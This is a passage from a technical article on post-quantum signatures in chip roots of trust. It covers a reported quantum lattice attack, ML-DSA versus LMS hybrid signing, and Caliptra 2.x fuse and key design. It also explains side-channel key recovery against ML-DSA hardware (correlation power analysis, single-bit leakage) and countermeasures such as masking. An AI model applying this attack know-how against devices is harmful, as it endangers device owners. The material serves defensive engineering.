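Here n is the degree of the ring, k is the *rank* (the number of ring-sized components in the lattice) and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this growth is *quasi-polynomial*, which is much slower than exponential. If we ignore poly(k) and take logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. With an exponential attack, the same doubling might raise it from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶. These numbers illustrate only how the cost grows.

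The new attack is impractical at today's sizes. CIRG, which calls the attack's scale "galactic", used AI models to improve it and estimate how many operations it would need against ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. ML-DSA-44 is meant to resist attacks of roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, so a sensible attacker would use an older algorithm.

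### Why the degree of 256 matters

The new algorithm improves relative to older attacks as n grows, but n is 256 in every version of ML-DSA. The stronger versions instead have more polynomials in the table A, which is four by four in ML-DSA-44, six by five in ML-DSA-65 and eight by seven in ML-DSA-87. The larger tables increase k, which makes the new attack harder.

Ryan (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, makes the same point in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* for all of NIST's lattice schemes, whose rings have degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. These include FN-DSA, a more compact signature that NIST has also chosen to standardise. FN-DSA reaches its higher security level by doubling the degree from 512 to 1,024, and the new attack improves as the degree grows. The attack is still impractical against FN-DSA, but a chip maker considering the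 scheme for its smaller signatures should take this into account.

Fixing the degree at 256 doesn't rule out a better attack. With n = 256, the formula gives a cost of about 2⁶⁴ raised to the power poly(k). For the cost to exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰, poly(k) must be at least 16 for ML-DSA-44. If someone found a version where it was only 2, the cost would fall to about 2¹²⁸, and at 1 it would be 2⁶⁴. This crude calculation leaves out the other factors, but it shows why experts are watching the rank. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who writes that the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this part of the formula.

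Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) had taken a more pessimistic view in *Now It Can Be Told*. He wrote that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and that large constants in such algorithms very often come down. Such constants do often fall, but ordinary tuning is unlikely to be enough here. The estimate for breaking RSA-2048 fell from 20 million qubits to one million in six years, a factor of 20. Reducing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to 2¹²⁸ would take a factor of 2⁸⁷², which would require a new idea. A single new idea about the rank could achieve the whole reduction at once, so a long period without progress would not be very reassuring.

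### Why confidence fell

Anthropic said the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), the company called the results a "limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in future.

The new algorithm exploits the extra structure of the ring. According to Ryan, the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored that structure, and cryptographers assumed that structured lattices were as hard to break as generic ones. Designers could therefore use a ring to save memory without an obvious loss of security. The algorithm shows that the structure helps a quantum attacker when the degree is extremely large, but nobody knows yet whether it also helps at a degree of 256.

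Anthropic's other findings were more encouraging. CIRG reports that the company found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthened the theory behind unstructured schemes. This is meaningful evidence for them, though a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof. Aaronson had asked years earlier why NIST didn't accept larger keys in return for less structure. The question is fair for servers and laptops, but larger keys could be a serious obstacle in a root of trust with tens of kilobytes of memory.

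CIRG also mentions a separate group of recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. The computation they require grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. They build on an OpenAI result that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. CIRG does not estimate how much computation these attacks require or suggest that they threaten current sizes. If they improve, they could matter sooner than Anthropic's algorithm, because an attacker would not have to wait for a quantum computer.

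### What NIST and others said

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security" of its post-quantum standards. It also said it was prudent and urgent to re-evaluate its projections given what AI can now do. Ryan had expected the implications for the standards to take weeks or months to work out. NIST took three days, but it may have had longer to study the results because the US government had seen them before publication.

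Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA guidance of 2 December left the lattice standards unchanged. They add that it was unclear whether the agencies' warning about AI discoveries referred to Anthropic's work. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, supported the government's advice to move to post-quantum systems.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also decided not to wait. In *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), Cloudflare says that the attacks would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. Two days later, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. These positions are consistent because a quantum computer that could break elliptic curves would be far smaller than one that could run the new attack, so delay would leave systems exposed to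 the easier attack.

CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the algorithm soon. No more efficient version seems to have appeared in the first few days, but that is too short a time to mean much. Ryan advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now and to prepare for a new key size or algorithm in case NIST ever withdraws the current one. That is good advice for software, but boot ROM designers have to make those preparations before production starts.

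### Choosing the highest security level

CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-DSA, the highest level has a public key of 2,592 bytes and a signature of 4,627 bytes, compared with 1,312 and 2,420 bytes at the lowest. It also needs more memory and time. These requirements are modest for a chip that sells for thousands of dollars, provided the designers plan for them.

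The extra margin helps against attacks that improve gradually. Suppose a new method halved the effective strength of ML-DSA, as Mythos did to HAWK. ML-DSA-44 would drop from roughly 128 bits to 64, which a well-funded attacker could break, so a ROM that uses it would be obsolete. ML-DSA-87, which is designed to match a 256-bit cipher key, would still have 128 bits, and a ROM that uses it could stay in use for the rest of the chip's life.

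A higher security level gives much less protection if someone finds an attack whose difficulty doesn't depend on rank, since all three versions of ML-DSA use the same ring. By the crude calculation above, breaking any of them would then take about 2⁶⁴ operations. ML-DSA-87 is still worth choosing, but the maker also needs protection against a failure of structured lattices as a whole.

### What hybrid signing protects

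Hybrid signing requires two signatures based on different mathematical problems. The verifier accepts a message only if both are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes.

Many hybrid proposals pair ML-DSA with an elliptic curve, because elliptic-curve signatures are small and their code is mature. This protects against a flaw in ML-DSA that someone can exploit with an ordinary computer, but it adds no protection against Anthropic's algorithm. Anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run that algorithm could easily break P-384 too, since breaking it takes only about 2,000 logical qubits. Pairing ML-DSA with a hash-based scheme protects against both attacks.

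| Event | ML-DSA-87 and P-384 | ML-DSA-87 and LMS |
|---|---|---|
| A quantum computer breaks elliptic curves | Safe while ML-DSA holds | Safe |
| Someone breaks ML-DSA on an ordinary computer | Safe until a quantum computer breaks P-384 | Safe while LMS holds |
| Someone breaks ML-DSA on a quantum computer | Forger succeeds | Safe while LMS holds |
| The signer reuses an LMS one-time key | Does not apply | Safe while ML-DSA holds |
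| A thief obtains both private keys | Forger succeeds | Forger succeeds |

For firmware, the pair in the right-hand column, LMS and ML-DSA, is a strong choice. The two signatures together take 6,247 bytes, which is negligible in a firmware file of several hundred kilobytes. LMS is more likely to fail through careless record-keeping than through new mathematics, while the opposite is true of ML-DSA, so both are very unlikely to fail at once.

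For attestation, the chip can't easily use LMS, so P-384 is the realistic choice to pair with ML-DSA. It adds only 96 bytes to each signature. Until a quantum computer exists, P-384 protects the chip's identity if ML-DSA proves weak or its new code contains programming errors. After that, the chip's identity depends on ML-DSA alone.

Hybrid signing leaves several other weaknesses in place. Both of a chip's identity keys normally come from the same device secret, so someone who extracts the secret gets both. Forged firmware that can copy one key can probably copy the other. If the verifier checks both signatures against the same weak hash of the message, one collision defeats both, much as AMD's use of AES-CMAC undermined its sound RSA signatures. A verifier that still accepts older messages with only one signature lets a forger bypass the hybrid rule. Neither signature stops an attacker from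 installing old, vulnerable firmware that the maker signed correctly.

The maker also takes on a new risk because it needs both keys to release an update. If it loses either key or uses up its LMS tree, it can no longer update its chips. Spare key slots for each scheme reduce this risk.

### A hash-based fallback in ROM

A maker might prefer to check only ML-DSA in normal use and keep an LMS verifier in the ROM for emergencies, when a selector fuse would turn on the LMS check. Skipping the LMS check in normal use makes each start slightly faster, and the maker's staff don't have to manage LMS keys unless lattice cryptography is broken.

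The saving is small, however, because the ROM needs both verifiers either way and an LMS check would take less than a millisecond at one microsecond per hash. Requiring both signatures from the first day also avoids having to burn the fuse on every chip before a forger can use the break. If the ROM has room for only one verifier, LMS is the better choice for firmware, since hash functions have shown no comparable sign of weakness. A quantum computer can speed up the search for a matching input, but with 24-byte hashes it would still need about 2⁹⁶ steps. Anthropic's experiments in the summer of 2026 found gains of less than a factor of ten, even against SHA-1, which was already weak.

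The chip's identity needs a separate fallback from the firmware check, using a scheme that the chip can sign with. SLH-DSA could work if the chip uses it very rarely. The ROM would derive an SLH-DSA key from the device secret with its own label, and the factory would certify the 64-byte public key. The chip would never use this key for routine attestation. If lattice schemes were broken in 2035, for example, the chip would use it to sign one statement endorsing a new identity key for whatever algorithm had replaced ML-DSA. Signing would take three seconds and produce a 30 KB signature, which is acceptable for something that happens once.

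An SLH-DSA endorsement, unlike one made with an elliptic-curve key, would still be trustworthy after the break, so chips in warehouses would not miss a deadline. The maker would have to fit SLH-DSA signing code, which is larger than a verifier, into the ROM or a small firmware stage that never changes. A chip with only an ML-DSA identity would have to be re-enrolled another way, such as with a symmetric secret that the maker stored at the factory.

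## How Caliptra 2.x builds ML-DSA into a chip

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip makers copy into their own processors, and its 2.x versions contain both LMS and ML-DSA. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance. Anyone can download the circuit design, ROM code and firmware. In the main specification, the CHIPS Alliance (2025) says it intends makers to use this code unmodified, so outsiders can inspect the ROM before buying a chip, which is rarely possible with proprietary designs. But if an algorithm in Caliptra's ROM fails, it fails in several companies' chips at once.

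### Versions, modes and real chips

| Version | Date on the project's roadmap | Signatures on Caliptra's firmware | Identity keys | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | P-384, with LMS as an option | P-384 | First release |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | As in 1.0 | P-384 | Bug fixes, faster elliptic-curve and LMS checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | P-384 and either LMS or ML-DSA-87 | P-384 and ML-DSA-87 | Can control the start-up of the whole chip |
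| 2.1 | September 2025 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | Post-quantum key exchange for encryption |

These are target dates for the design, which a maker must then fit into its own chip before freezing the ROM, manufacturing the chip and testing it. The main 2.0 specification came out in July 2025, three months after the roadmap's date. NXP's researchers allow a year between freezing a ROM and delivering chips. If the whole process takes at least that long, a maker that started from the April 2025 design could not have delivered chips before April 2026. Saarinen reported in early 2025, in *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks*, that Caliptra 1.0 was already in commercial data-centre chips, while companies had only announced plans for 2.0. A buyer who sees Caliptra on a data sheet should therefore ask for the version number, because a 1.x chip has no ML-DSA identity.

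The buyer should also ask which mode the chip uses. In *passive mode*, the only one in version 1.x, the maker's start-up code loads and checks the rest of the chip's firmware. Caliptra checks its own firmware, records measurements of everything else and signs attestation reports. In *subsystem mode*, which version 2.0 added, Caliptra also authorises the other firmware before it runs. An accelerator with Caliptra 2.0 in passive mode could have a post-quantum identity while the check on its main firmware still relied only on elliptic-curve cryptography.

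### From the fuses to two certificates

Caliptra's device secret starts as a random 512-bit seed. In subsystem mode, the chip can generate the seed with its own random number generator, or the factory can supply it. The fuses hold only a scrambled version of the seed. At each cold start, a dedicated circuit unscrambles it into a *key vault*, a small memory whose contents the ROM can use in calculations but cannot read.

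The key that unscrambles the seed can be the same in every chip of a model or different in each. The CHIPS Alliance prefers a different key in each chip, because an attacker could take one chip apart to get a shared key and then use it on the fuse contents of others. The specification warns makers that any secret shared across a whole design loses its value within several quarters, because nobody will notice the loss of a single chip.

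The ROM derives the two identity keys from the secret using the labelled steps described earlier, and erases the secret as soon as it has the first derived value. It keeps the 48-byte elliptic-curve private key in the vault, but for ML-DSA it keeps only the 32-byte seed.

The maker then has to certify both public keys. The CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification and its provisioning guide describe the following procedure:

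1. The ROM creates a certificate request for each public key, signs it with the matching private key, and checks its own signature.
2. It computes an HMAC over the requests with a secret that the maker's signing equipment can also use.
3. The factory's test equipment reads the requests from the chip and passes them to a hardware security module on an isolated network.
4. The module checks the HMAC and signs two device certificates, one for each key.

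Version 1.0 had no HMAC on the request, so someone with access to the connection between the chip and the certificate authority could have substituted a request for a different key and received a genuine certificate for it.

The main specification recommends keeping only each certificate's signature in fuses and rebuilding the rest from a template in the firmware. This is practical for an elliptic-curve signature, which takes 768 fuses, but an ML-DSA-87 signature would take 37,016. The CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide instead suggests storing the signatures in the chip's ordinary non-volatile memory or in an online service. Owners who depend on an online service should keep their own copies of the certificates in case the maker shuts it down.

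The main specification also describes each certificate as dual-signed, but the 2.1 ROM builds two parallel certificate chains, one using only P-384 and the other only ML-DSA-87. A verifier gets the benefit of hybrid signing only if it checks both chains and confirms that they contain the same serial number.

### Later keys and their expiry dates

Caliptra adds a *local key* (LDevID in the standards) between the identity key and the keys that depend on firmware. It derives this key from the device secret and up to 256 bits of *field entropy*, random data that the owner burns into the chip's fuses after delivery. The identity key signs the local key's certificate.

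The local key protects the owner from a thief who copied the device secret before the chip arrived. The thief can compute the identity key but not a local key that depends on data added later. The owner records the new local key when first admitting the chip and checks the chip against that record afterwards. The first check must happen somewhere secure, because the thief could still impersonate the chip at that point. The chip has four slots for field entropy, so owners can change the local key at most four times. If none are left when the chip is resold, it still works but keeps the local key it had under its previous owner.

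The ROM next derives keys for the first updatable stage of Caliptra's firmware. It derives them from the local key's secret, a measurement of that stage, and settings such as whether debugging is enabled and which of the maker's keys signed the firmware. That stage then measures the main firmware and derives the next keys. Each step produces an elliptic-curve key pair and an ML-DSA key pair, and the chip signs a certificate for each. The main firmware can also certify keys for other parts of the chip, such as the processor that answers attestation requests.

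| Certificate | Signed with | notBefore | notAfter | What sets the notAfter date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Maker's certificate authority | The maker's choice | End of 9999 | Caliptra's specification |
| Local key | Identity key | 1 January 2023 | End of 9999 | A template in the boot ROM |
| First updatable stage | Local key | From the firmware file | From the firmware file | The maker or owner, for each release |
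| Main firmware | Key of the first updatable stage | From the firmware file | From the firmware file | The maker or owner, for each release |

Caliptra requires the identity certificate to expire in the year 9999, which the standards only recommend. It sets no lifetime for the maker's authority certificates, so the certificate chain can still fail much earlier. The chip doesn't use those certificates, and the maker can replace them without touching the chip.

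The key can't be renewed, but nothing in the hardware should stop a maker from signing a replacement identity certificate for it, because the chip doesn't read this certificate either. The CHIPS Alliance nevertheless calls the certificate non-renewable. A replacement would have to keep the serial number and key identifier that the factory burned into fuses, because the chip copies them into the certificates it creates.

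The dates on the last two certificates are easier to overlook. Suppose a maker releases firmware in January 2028 with an expiry date of January 2031. A GPU still running that firmware in February 2031 will create certificates that have already expired. The GPU has no clock and copies the dates from the firmware, so it will start normally, but a verifier that checks dates will reject it.

An owner can fix this without the maker. The firmware file has a field for the owner's dates, which override the maker's. The maker's signature doesn't cover that field, so the owner can enter new dates and sign the file again with the owner's keys. Attestation would then keep working even if the maker went out of business, as long as the maker's authority certificates were still valid.

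### How the ROM checks firmware

The fuses for the maker's key hold a 384-bit hash of two lists, which the specification calls *key descriptors*. One list contains the hashes of up to four elliptic-curve public keys, and the other contains the hashes of either up to 32 LMS keys or up to four ML-DSA keys. This lets 384 fuses cover as many as 36 keys, whose hashes would take 13,824 fuses if stored individually.

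A firmware file contains both lists, one full public key of each kind, and the signatures. The ROM goes through these steps:

1. It hashes the two lists and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It hashes each full public key and looks for the result in the matching list.
3. It checks that the fuses don't mark either key as revoked.
4. It verifies the maker's elliptic-curve signature and then its LMS or ML-DSA signature.
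5. It verifies two more signatures of the same kinds from the chip's owner.
6. It compares the hashes of the actual code with those in the signed part of the file.
7. It rejects the file if its security version is lower than the minimum in the fuses.

All four signatures must be valid, so this is hybrid signing as described earlier. The signatures cover only a short header in the file, which makes the check fast. The header contains a SHA-384 hash of a table, which contains SHA-384 hashes of the code, so all four signatures depend on that hash function.

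The owner's signature can cause trouble at resale, because if the first owner burns a hash of its keys into the fuses, the chip will reject firmware that a later owner signs with different keys. Caliptra 2.x has a procedure for transferring ownership, which records its progress in a separate field of 256 fuses. A buyer of used accelerators should check that the seller has completed that procedure or has never set an owner key.

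A two-bit fuse field selects LMS or ML-DSA. The ROM has no setting that requires both, so a maker can't combine them, which would be the strongest option for firmware. Once a quantum computer breaks elliptic curves, the firmware check will depend on the selected algorithm alone. LMS is therefore the safer choice for a maker that can keep reliable records of its one-time keys. With up to 32 trees available, the maker won't run out of signatures.

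The ROM contains the code for both algorithms, whichever one the maker selects. At every cold start, it runs both on examples with known answers and won't continue if a test fails. These tests reduce the risk that an unused verifier turns out to be faulty after years in storage, though they can't catch a mistake the examples don't trigger.

### How many key changes a chip can survive

The table lists the main fuse fields. Their widths come from the 2.0 and 2.1 specifications, and the times when the maker's keys are set come from the later 2.1.1 reference map.

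| Fuse field | Width in bits | When someone sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled seed of the device secret | 512 | At the factory |
| Field entropy | 256 | After delivery, by the owner |
| Hash of the maker's key lists | 384 | At the factory |
| Choice of LMS or ML-DSA | 2 | At the factory |
| Revoked elliptic-curve keys | 4 | During use |
| Revoked LMS keys | 32 | During use |
| Revoked ML-DSA keys | 4 | During use |
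| Minimum firmware security version | 128 | During use |

Each bit revokes one key. A maker with four elliptic-curve keys can revoke three and still sign firmware with the last. It can also replace an ML-DSA key three times. The chip can therefore survive three incidents in which thieves steal one key of each kind. It could survive six if each theft involved only one key, because the maker can replace the two kinds separately. A maker that chooses LMS instead of ML-DSA can change the LMS key up to 31 times, but can still change the elliptic-curve key only three times.

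The reference design may allow fewer LMS changes than that. A single fuse can be misread, so designers usually store important bits more than once. Ordinary error-correcting codes don't work for revocation bits, because the check bits become wrong as soon as the maker burns another fuse. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* therefore recommends storing each LMS bit twice. The 32 fuses then cover only 16 keys, or 15 changes, unless the maker adds redundancy in hardware.

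The maker has to generate all of these keys before the chip leaves the factory. The fused hash depends on every entry in the lists, so the maker can't add a new key later. It has to guard the spare keys for as long as the chips remain in use, preferably in several places. If it keeps all four pairs in one security module, a single theft could compromise every replacement. The CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the LMS trees in modules at different locations.

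Changing to a new signing key also requires a full restart. Caliptra can normally update its main firmware while the rest of the chip keeps working, but the ROM rejects such an update if it is signed with a different key from the one used at the last cold start. A cloud operator would have to take each accelerator out of service to complete the change, and the attestation keys would change too.

The 2.1.1 reference map raises these limits. It has 16 slots for hashes of the maker's key lists, each with its own choice of LMS or ML-DSA and its own revocation bits. With four pairs per slot, that would give 64 pairs, or 63 changes. However, the CHIPS Alliance lists both the hashes and the field that marks which slots are valid as factory settings. A buyer relying on the extra slots should ask the maker whether it has filled them and whether a chip can switch slots after delivery.

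### The size and speed of Adams Bridge

Adams Bridge is the circuit that performs ML-DSA in Caliptra 2.x. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives its area in version 2.0 as 0.114 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre manufacturing process. Its 57 KB of memory takes up about a fifth of that. The circuit would occupy about one part in 7,000 of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. That is negligible for a large GPU, but the area could matter for a small controller chip.

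Most of the area is used for protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. Without that protection, the circuit would need 0.037 square millimetres, and a signing attempt would take 26,600 clock cycles instead of 36,700. The specification for version 2.1 gives a slightly smaller area, 0.110 square millimetres, even though that circuit also handles ML-KEM, the post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut report in *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection* that redesigning some of the protected arithmetic saved area in 2.1, and that the combined circuit is about 3.4 times the size of Caliptra's P-384 circuit.

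| Operation, with protection | Clock cycles | Time at 400 MHz | Time at 600 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key generation | 15,600 | 39 µs | 26 µs |
| One signing attempt | 36,700 | 92 µs | 61 µs |
| Average signature | 146,800 | 367 µs | 245 µs |
| Verification | 18,800 | 47 µs | 31 µs |

*Adams Bridge Accelerator*, the designers' paper (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026), gives 26, 61 and 31 microseconds for the three operations. The 61 microseconds match a single signing attempt, not an average signature. About one signature in 10,000 needs more than 31 attempts, or 2.8 milliseconds at 400 MHz, so software that waits for a signature should allow several times the average.

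Even so, signing with ML-DSA is about five times as fast as with Caliptra's P-384 circuit, which takes 1.8 milliseconds per signature at 400 MHz. During a cold start, Caliptra signs three certificates with ML-DSA and may verify two ML-DSA signatures on its firmware. At 400 MHz, these operations add about 1.2 milliseconds on average to a start that should take less than 200 milliseconds according to the specification. ML-DSA is therefore fast enough for an accelerator's root of trust.

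The circuit has two features that suit it to a root of trust. One of its commands generates the private key from the seed and signs with it in a single operation, so firmware never handles the key. For verification, the circuit outputs a 64-byte value that firmware must compare with part of the signature. If the circuit output only a yes or no, an attacker could disturb the chip's power supply at the right moment and turn a "no" into a "yes" by changing one bit.

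Adams Bridge is much less flexible than firmware. It supports only ML-DSA-87, so it can't switch to the smaller versions of ML-DSA or to a larger one that NIST might define later. A sequence of internal instructions controls the calculation, and its designers describe this as a way to adapt to changes in the standard. They can change the sequence when they design the next circuit, but firmware on a finished chip can't, because the sequence is built into the hardware. Firmware can only tell the circuit to generate a key, sign or verify.

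### If ML-DSA had to be abandoned

Suppose in 2033 someone finds a practical attack on ML-DSA that runs on ordinary computers, while P-384 is still secure. The maker can't make the ROM stop using ML-DSA, so on chips whose fuses select it, every firmware file still needs an ML-DSA signature, even though anyone can now forge one. The P-384 signature still keeps out forged firmware. Verifiers can ignore the ML-DSA certificate chain and check only the P-384 one.

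The serious problem comes when a quantum computer breaks P-384 as well:

| Function | ML-DSA broken, P-384 secure | Both broken |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware check, fuses select LMS | Secure | Secure while LMS holds |
| Firmware check, fuses select ML-DSA | Depends on P-384 alone | Forged firmware runs |
| Identity and attestation | Depend on P-384 alone | Anyone can forge the chip's signatures |
| Permission to open debugging | Depends on P-384 alone | A forger can open it |

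Chips that use LMS keep a secure firmware check, but they still need ML-DSA for identity and debugging. The ROM can't create an LMS identity key. To open the debugging connection on a finished chip in subsystem mode, a technician has to send a message signed with both P-384 and ML-DSA, and the ROM offers no LMS alternative. Caliptra clears its own secrets before it opens the connection, so someone who forges this message shouldn't be able to read the identity key this way. Other parts of the accelerator may be less well protected, which the maker should consider when deciding what debugging can reach.

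Moving a chip from ML-DSA to LMS for firmware would require a second key-hash slot as well as a change to the two-bit fuse field. The reference ROM stores ML-DSA as one burned bit and LMS as two, so the hardware could in principle go from ML-DSA to LMS but never back. The fused hash covers a list of ML-DSA keys, and no list of LMS keys will match it, so the second slot must already contain the hash of an LMS list. A maker that prefers ML-DSA could fill that slot at the factory using a few hundred fuses. It would also have to provide a secure way to switch slots and use it before forged firmware could run.

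A new identity algorithm would have to run as firmware on Caliptra's processor or on the maker's controller beside it. The new key also needs a secret that stays the same after updates. Besides the chain of keys tied to security versions, the 2.1 ROM leaves two secrets in the vault for such uses, one from the identity key's level and one from the local key's level. Firmware can't read them directly, but it can have Caliptra derive a key from them and compute an HMAC with it. The result could seed a new key pair.

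Message size could limit the choice of algorithm. In subsystem mode, version 2.1 accepts messages of up to 16 KB through the *mailbox*, the memory that Caliptra uses to exchange data with the rest of the chip. The smaller SLH-DSA signatures fit easily, but firmware would have to transfer the strongest version's signatures in pieces.

The maker then has to certify the new key. If P-384 has also failed by then, the maker could use the symmetric method described earlier. To set this up, each chip would compute an HMAC of a fixed label at the factory, using one of these derived keys, and the maker would store the result as the shared secret. Forged firmware could compute the same value, so this works well only on chips whose firmware check is still secure, which is another reason to favour LMS.

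NIST could also withdraw ML-DSA before anyone had a practical attack. The withdrawal would not make the chip less secure, but after 2035 a federal verifier could accept neither of the chip's identity algorithms, because NIST will also have disallowed P-384 by then. A chip sold in 2030 with a ten-year working life would have no approved identity in its last years unless its maker had prepared a third identity.

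## Keeping ML-DSA keys from leaking out of the chip

An attacker may be able to work out a chip's private ML-DSA key by measuring its power use or timing while it signs, even if the algorithm is sound. The power that a circuit draws depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, and a calculation may take longer for some secrets than for others. Cryptographers call such clues *side channels*. The firmware check doesn't have this problem, because verifying a signature uses only public data.

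An accelerator's owner may be the attacker, whereas most device owners want their keys to stay secret, so an attacker first has to get hold of the device. The smuggler in the Singapore example owns the GPU whose private key they need, so they can open the server, attach instruments and request signatures for weeks. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) gives about 100 measurements a minute as typical for a probe that picks up electromagnetic emissions. At that rate, 10,000 measurements take less than two hours and a million take a week.

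The attacker doesn't need the identity key either, because an attestation key and its certificates are enough to answer a verifier's nonce. The attestation key signs a new report whenever someone asks for one. On a Caliptra chip, the identity key mainly signs one certificate at each cold start, and that certificate's contents rarely change, which should give an attacker much less data to analyze.

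### How power use reveals a key

A chip uses energy when a stored bit changes. Going from 0000 to 0111 changes three bits, so it draws a little more power than going from 0000 to 0001, which changes only one.

When a chip signs with ML-DSA, it computes z = y + cs₁, where s₁ is secret and the challenge c is public. An attacker can guess one coefficient of s₁, calculate how many bits would change in each of several thousand signatures, and compare those predictions with the chip's measured power use. The correct guess should match best. This method, called *correlation power analysis*, recovers the secret one coefficient at a time, so the attacker has to test about 8.4 million values for each of 1,792 coefficients rather than every combination of them.

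Timing is less of a problem. The CHIPS Alliance notes that Adams Bridge doesn't sign in constant time, because the number of restarts varies. But the chance of a restart doesn't depend on the secret key, so the total time should reveal very little about it.

The random mask y needs protection too, since anyone who learns y can subtract it from z. *Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* (Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann, 2026) shows that an attacker can recover the key from a single leaked bit position of y even when 49% of the readings are wrong, although this takes many signatures. With perfect readings of the most useful bit, fewer than 1,000 signatures were enough. A leak that looks negligible in one measurement can therefore be serious on a chip that signs for ten years.

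### Masking and shuffling

*Masking* splits a secret into random shares and calculates with each share separately. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the last digit. The chip might split 7 into 4 and 3 for one signature, and into 9 and 8 for the next. To multiply by 3, it multiplies each share, so 4 and 3 become 2 and 9. These add up to 11, which has the same last digit as 3 × 7 = 21. The circuit never handles the 7, and each share on its own is a random digit.

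Two shares give *first-order* protection, meaning no single point in the calculation reveals the secret on average. An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, but random noise makes this harder. More shares make an attack harder still, but don't rule it out. Iskander and Kirah cite researchers who recovered ML-DSA keys from software with second-order masking using only 700 measurements.

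Masking adds a lot of overhead to ML-DSA because the algorithm mixes arithmetic with hashing. Shares that add up to the secret suit the arithmetic, but hashing works on individual bits and needs a different kind of share. The chip has to convert between the two without putting the secret back together.

*Shuffling* adds less overhead. The chip performs independent steps in a varying order, so the attacker doesn't know which coefficient the chip is processing at a given moment.

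Adams Bridge combines masking and shuffling. To multiply polynomials quickly, it converts them into a form in which it can multiply coefficient by coefficient, then converts the product back in eight layers of arithmetic. According to Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, who helped design it, the circuit masks the multiplication and the first of the eight layers, and only shuffles the other seven. This partial protection makes the logic about six times larger. Protecting Caliptra's P-384 circuit increased its running time by half but added almost no area.

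### The attack on the October 2024 design

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025), in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, published the first attack on Adams Bridge. They loaded a version from late October 2024 onto an Artix-7, a programmable test chip, and measured its power use while it signed. With 10,000 measurements, they could identify secret coefficients with 99.99% confidence. Repeating this for every coefficient would give an attacker the whole key. Earlier attacks of this type on Dilithium hardware needed 66,000 to 70,000 measurements.

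Adams Bridge clears its registers to zero between operations so that no secrets remain. This safety feature made it easier for the researchers to predict the bit changes, because they knew each register held zero before the multiplication began.

The circuit also signed deterministically, so the same message always gave the same signature. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh argue that adding randomness to each signature would make their attack much less effective. The randomness would probably help less than they suggest, because every signature still contains the challenge that the attacker needs. The later specification lets firmware supply the random value, so a maker can add randomness without a new circuit.

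The result is a serious warning about unprotected ML-DSA hardware, but the October 2024 version tested had neither masking nor shuffling, and its documentation didn't claim that it resisted such attacks. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) did not test the finished design, but a buyer could think the attack worked on that design because the paper describes its target simply as the initial release, for Caliptra 2.0.

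### Saarinen's critique of the partial protection

Saarinen examined the partly masked version of May 2025 and judged it more harshly than its designers did. The circuit stores and unpacks the secret key without masking, and it doesn't protect key generation at all. The designers argue that correlation power analysis needs a secret to interact with changing inputs, which doesn't happen in key generation. That argument is reasonable for correlation power analysis, but other methods exist. Adams Bridge can also regenerate the key from its seed for every signature, so an attacker may be able to observe the same key generation thousands of times.

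Saarinen tested the design by simulating it and counting how many bits changed in each clock cycle. The test compared two groups of signatures, one with a fixed secret and one with random secrets. If the circuit leaks nothing, the average activity in the two groups should be about the same. The usual statistic for this is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

where m is a group's average, v its variance and n its number of measurements. Testers treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of leakage. In 11,000 simulated measurements, Saarinen found a value of 185 where the circuit unpacks the secret key. Values of 54 to 81, ignoring sign, appeared in the arithmetic units, including masked ones, which may mean that the masking itself contains errors.

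These values would be much lower on a real chip, because a simulation has no electrical noise. Saarinen's slides show leakage but no recovered key, although the talk was advertised as presenting ways to break through the masking. Saarinen points out that Adams Bridge may be hard to attack in practice because it is fast and moves many bits at once, so an attacker learns little about any one bit.

### What a million clean measurements show

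In their own tests, published in February 2026, Bisheh-Niasar and the other designers report finding no first-order leakage in "critical datapaths" over up to one million measurements. If a leak is steady, t grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a test with a million measurements can detect a leak one-tenth as large as a test with 10,000 can. The result is good evidence that the masking works where the designers tested it.

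The four graphs in Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut's slides cover the multiplication and the inverse conversion for ML-DSA and ML-KEM. None covers the unpacking of the secret key, where Saarinen found the largest leak. The designers used a programmable test chip with a 10 MHz clock. A finished accelerator has different wiring and a much faster clock, which could make leaks larger or smaller.

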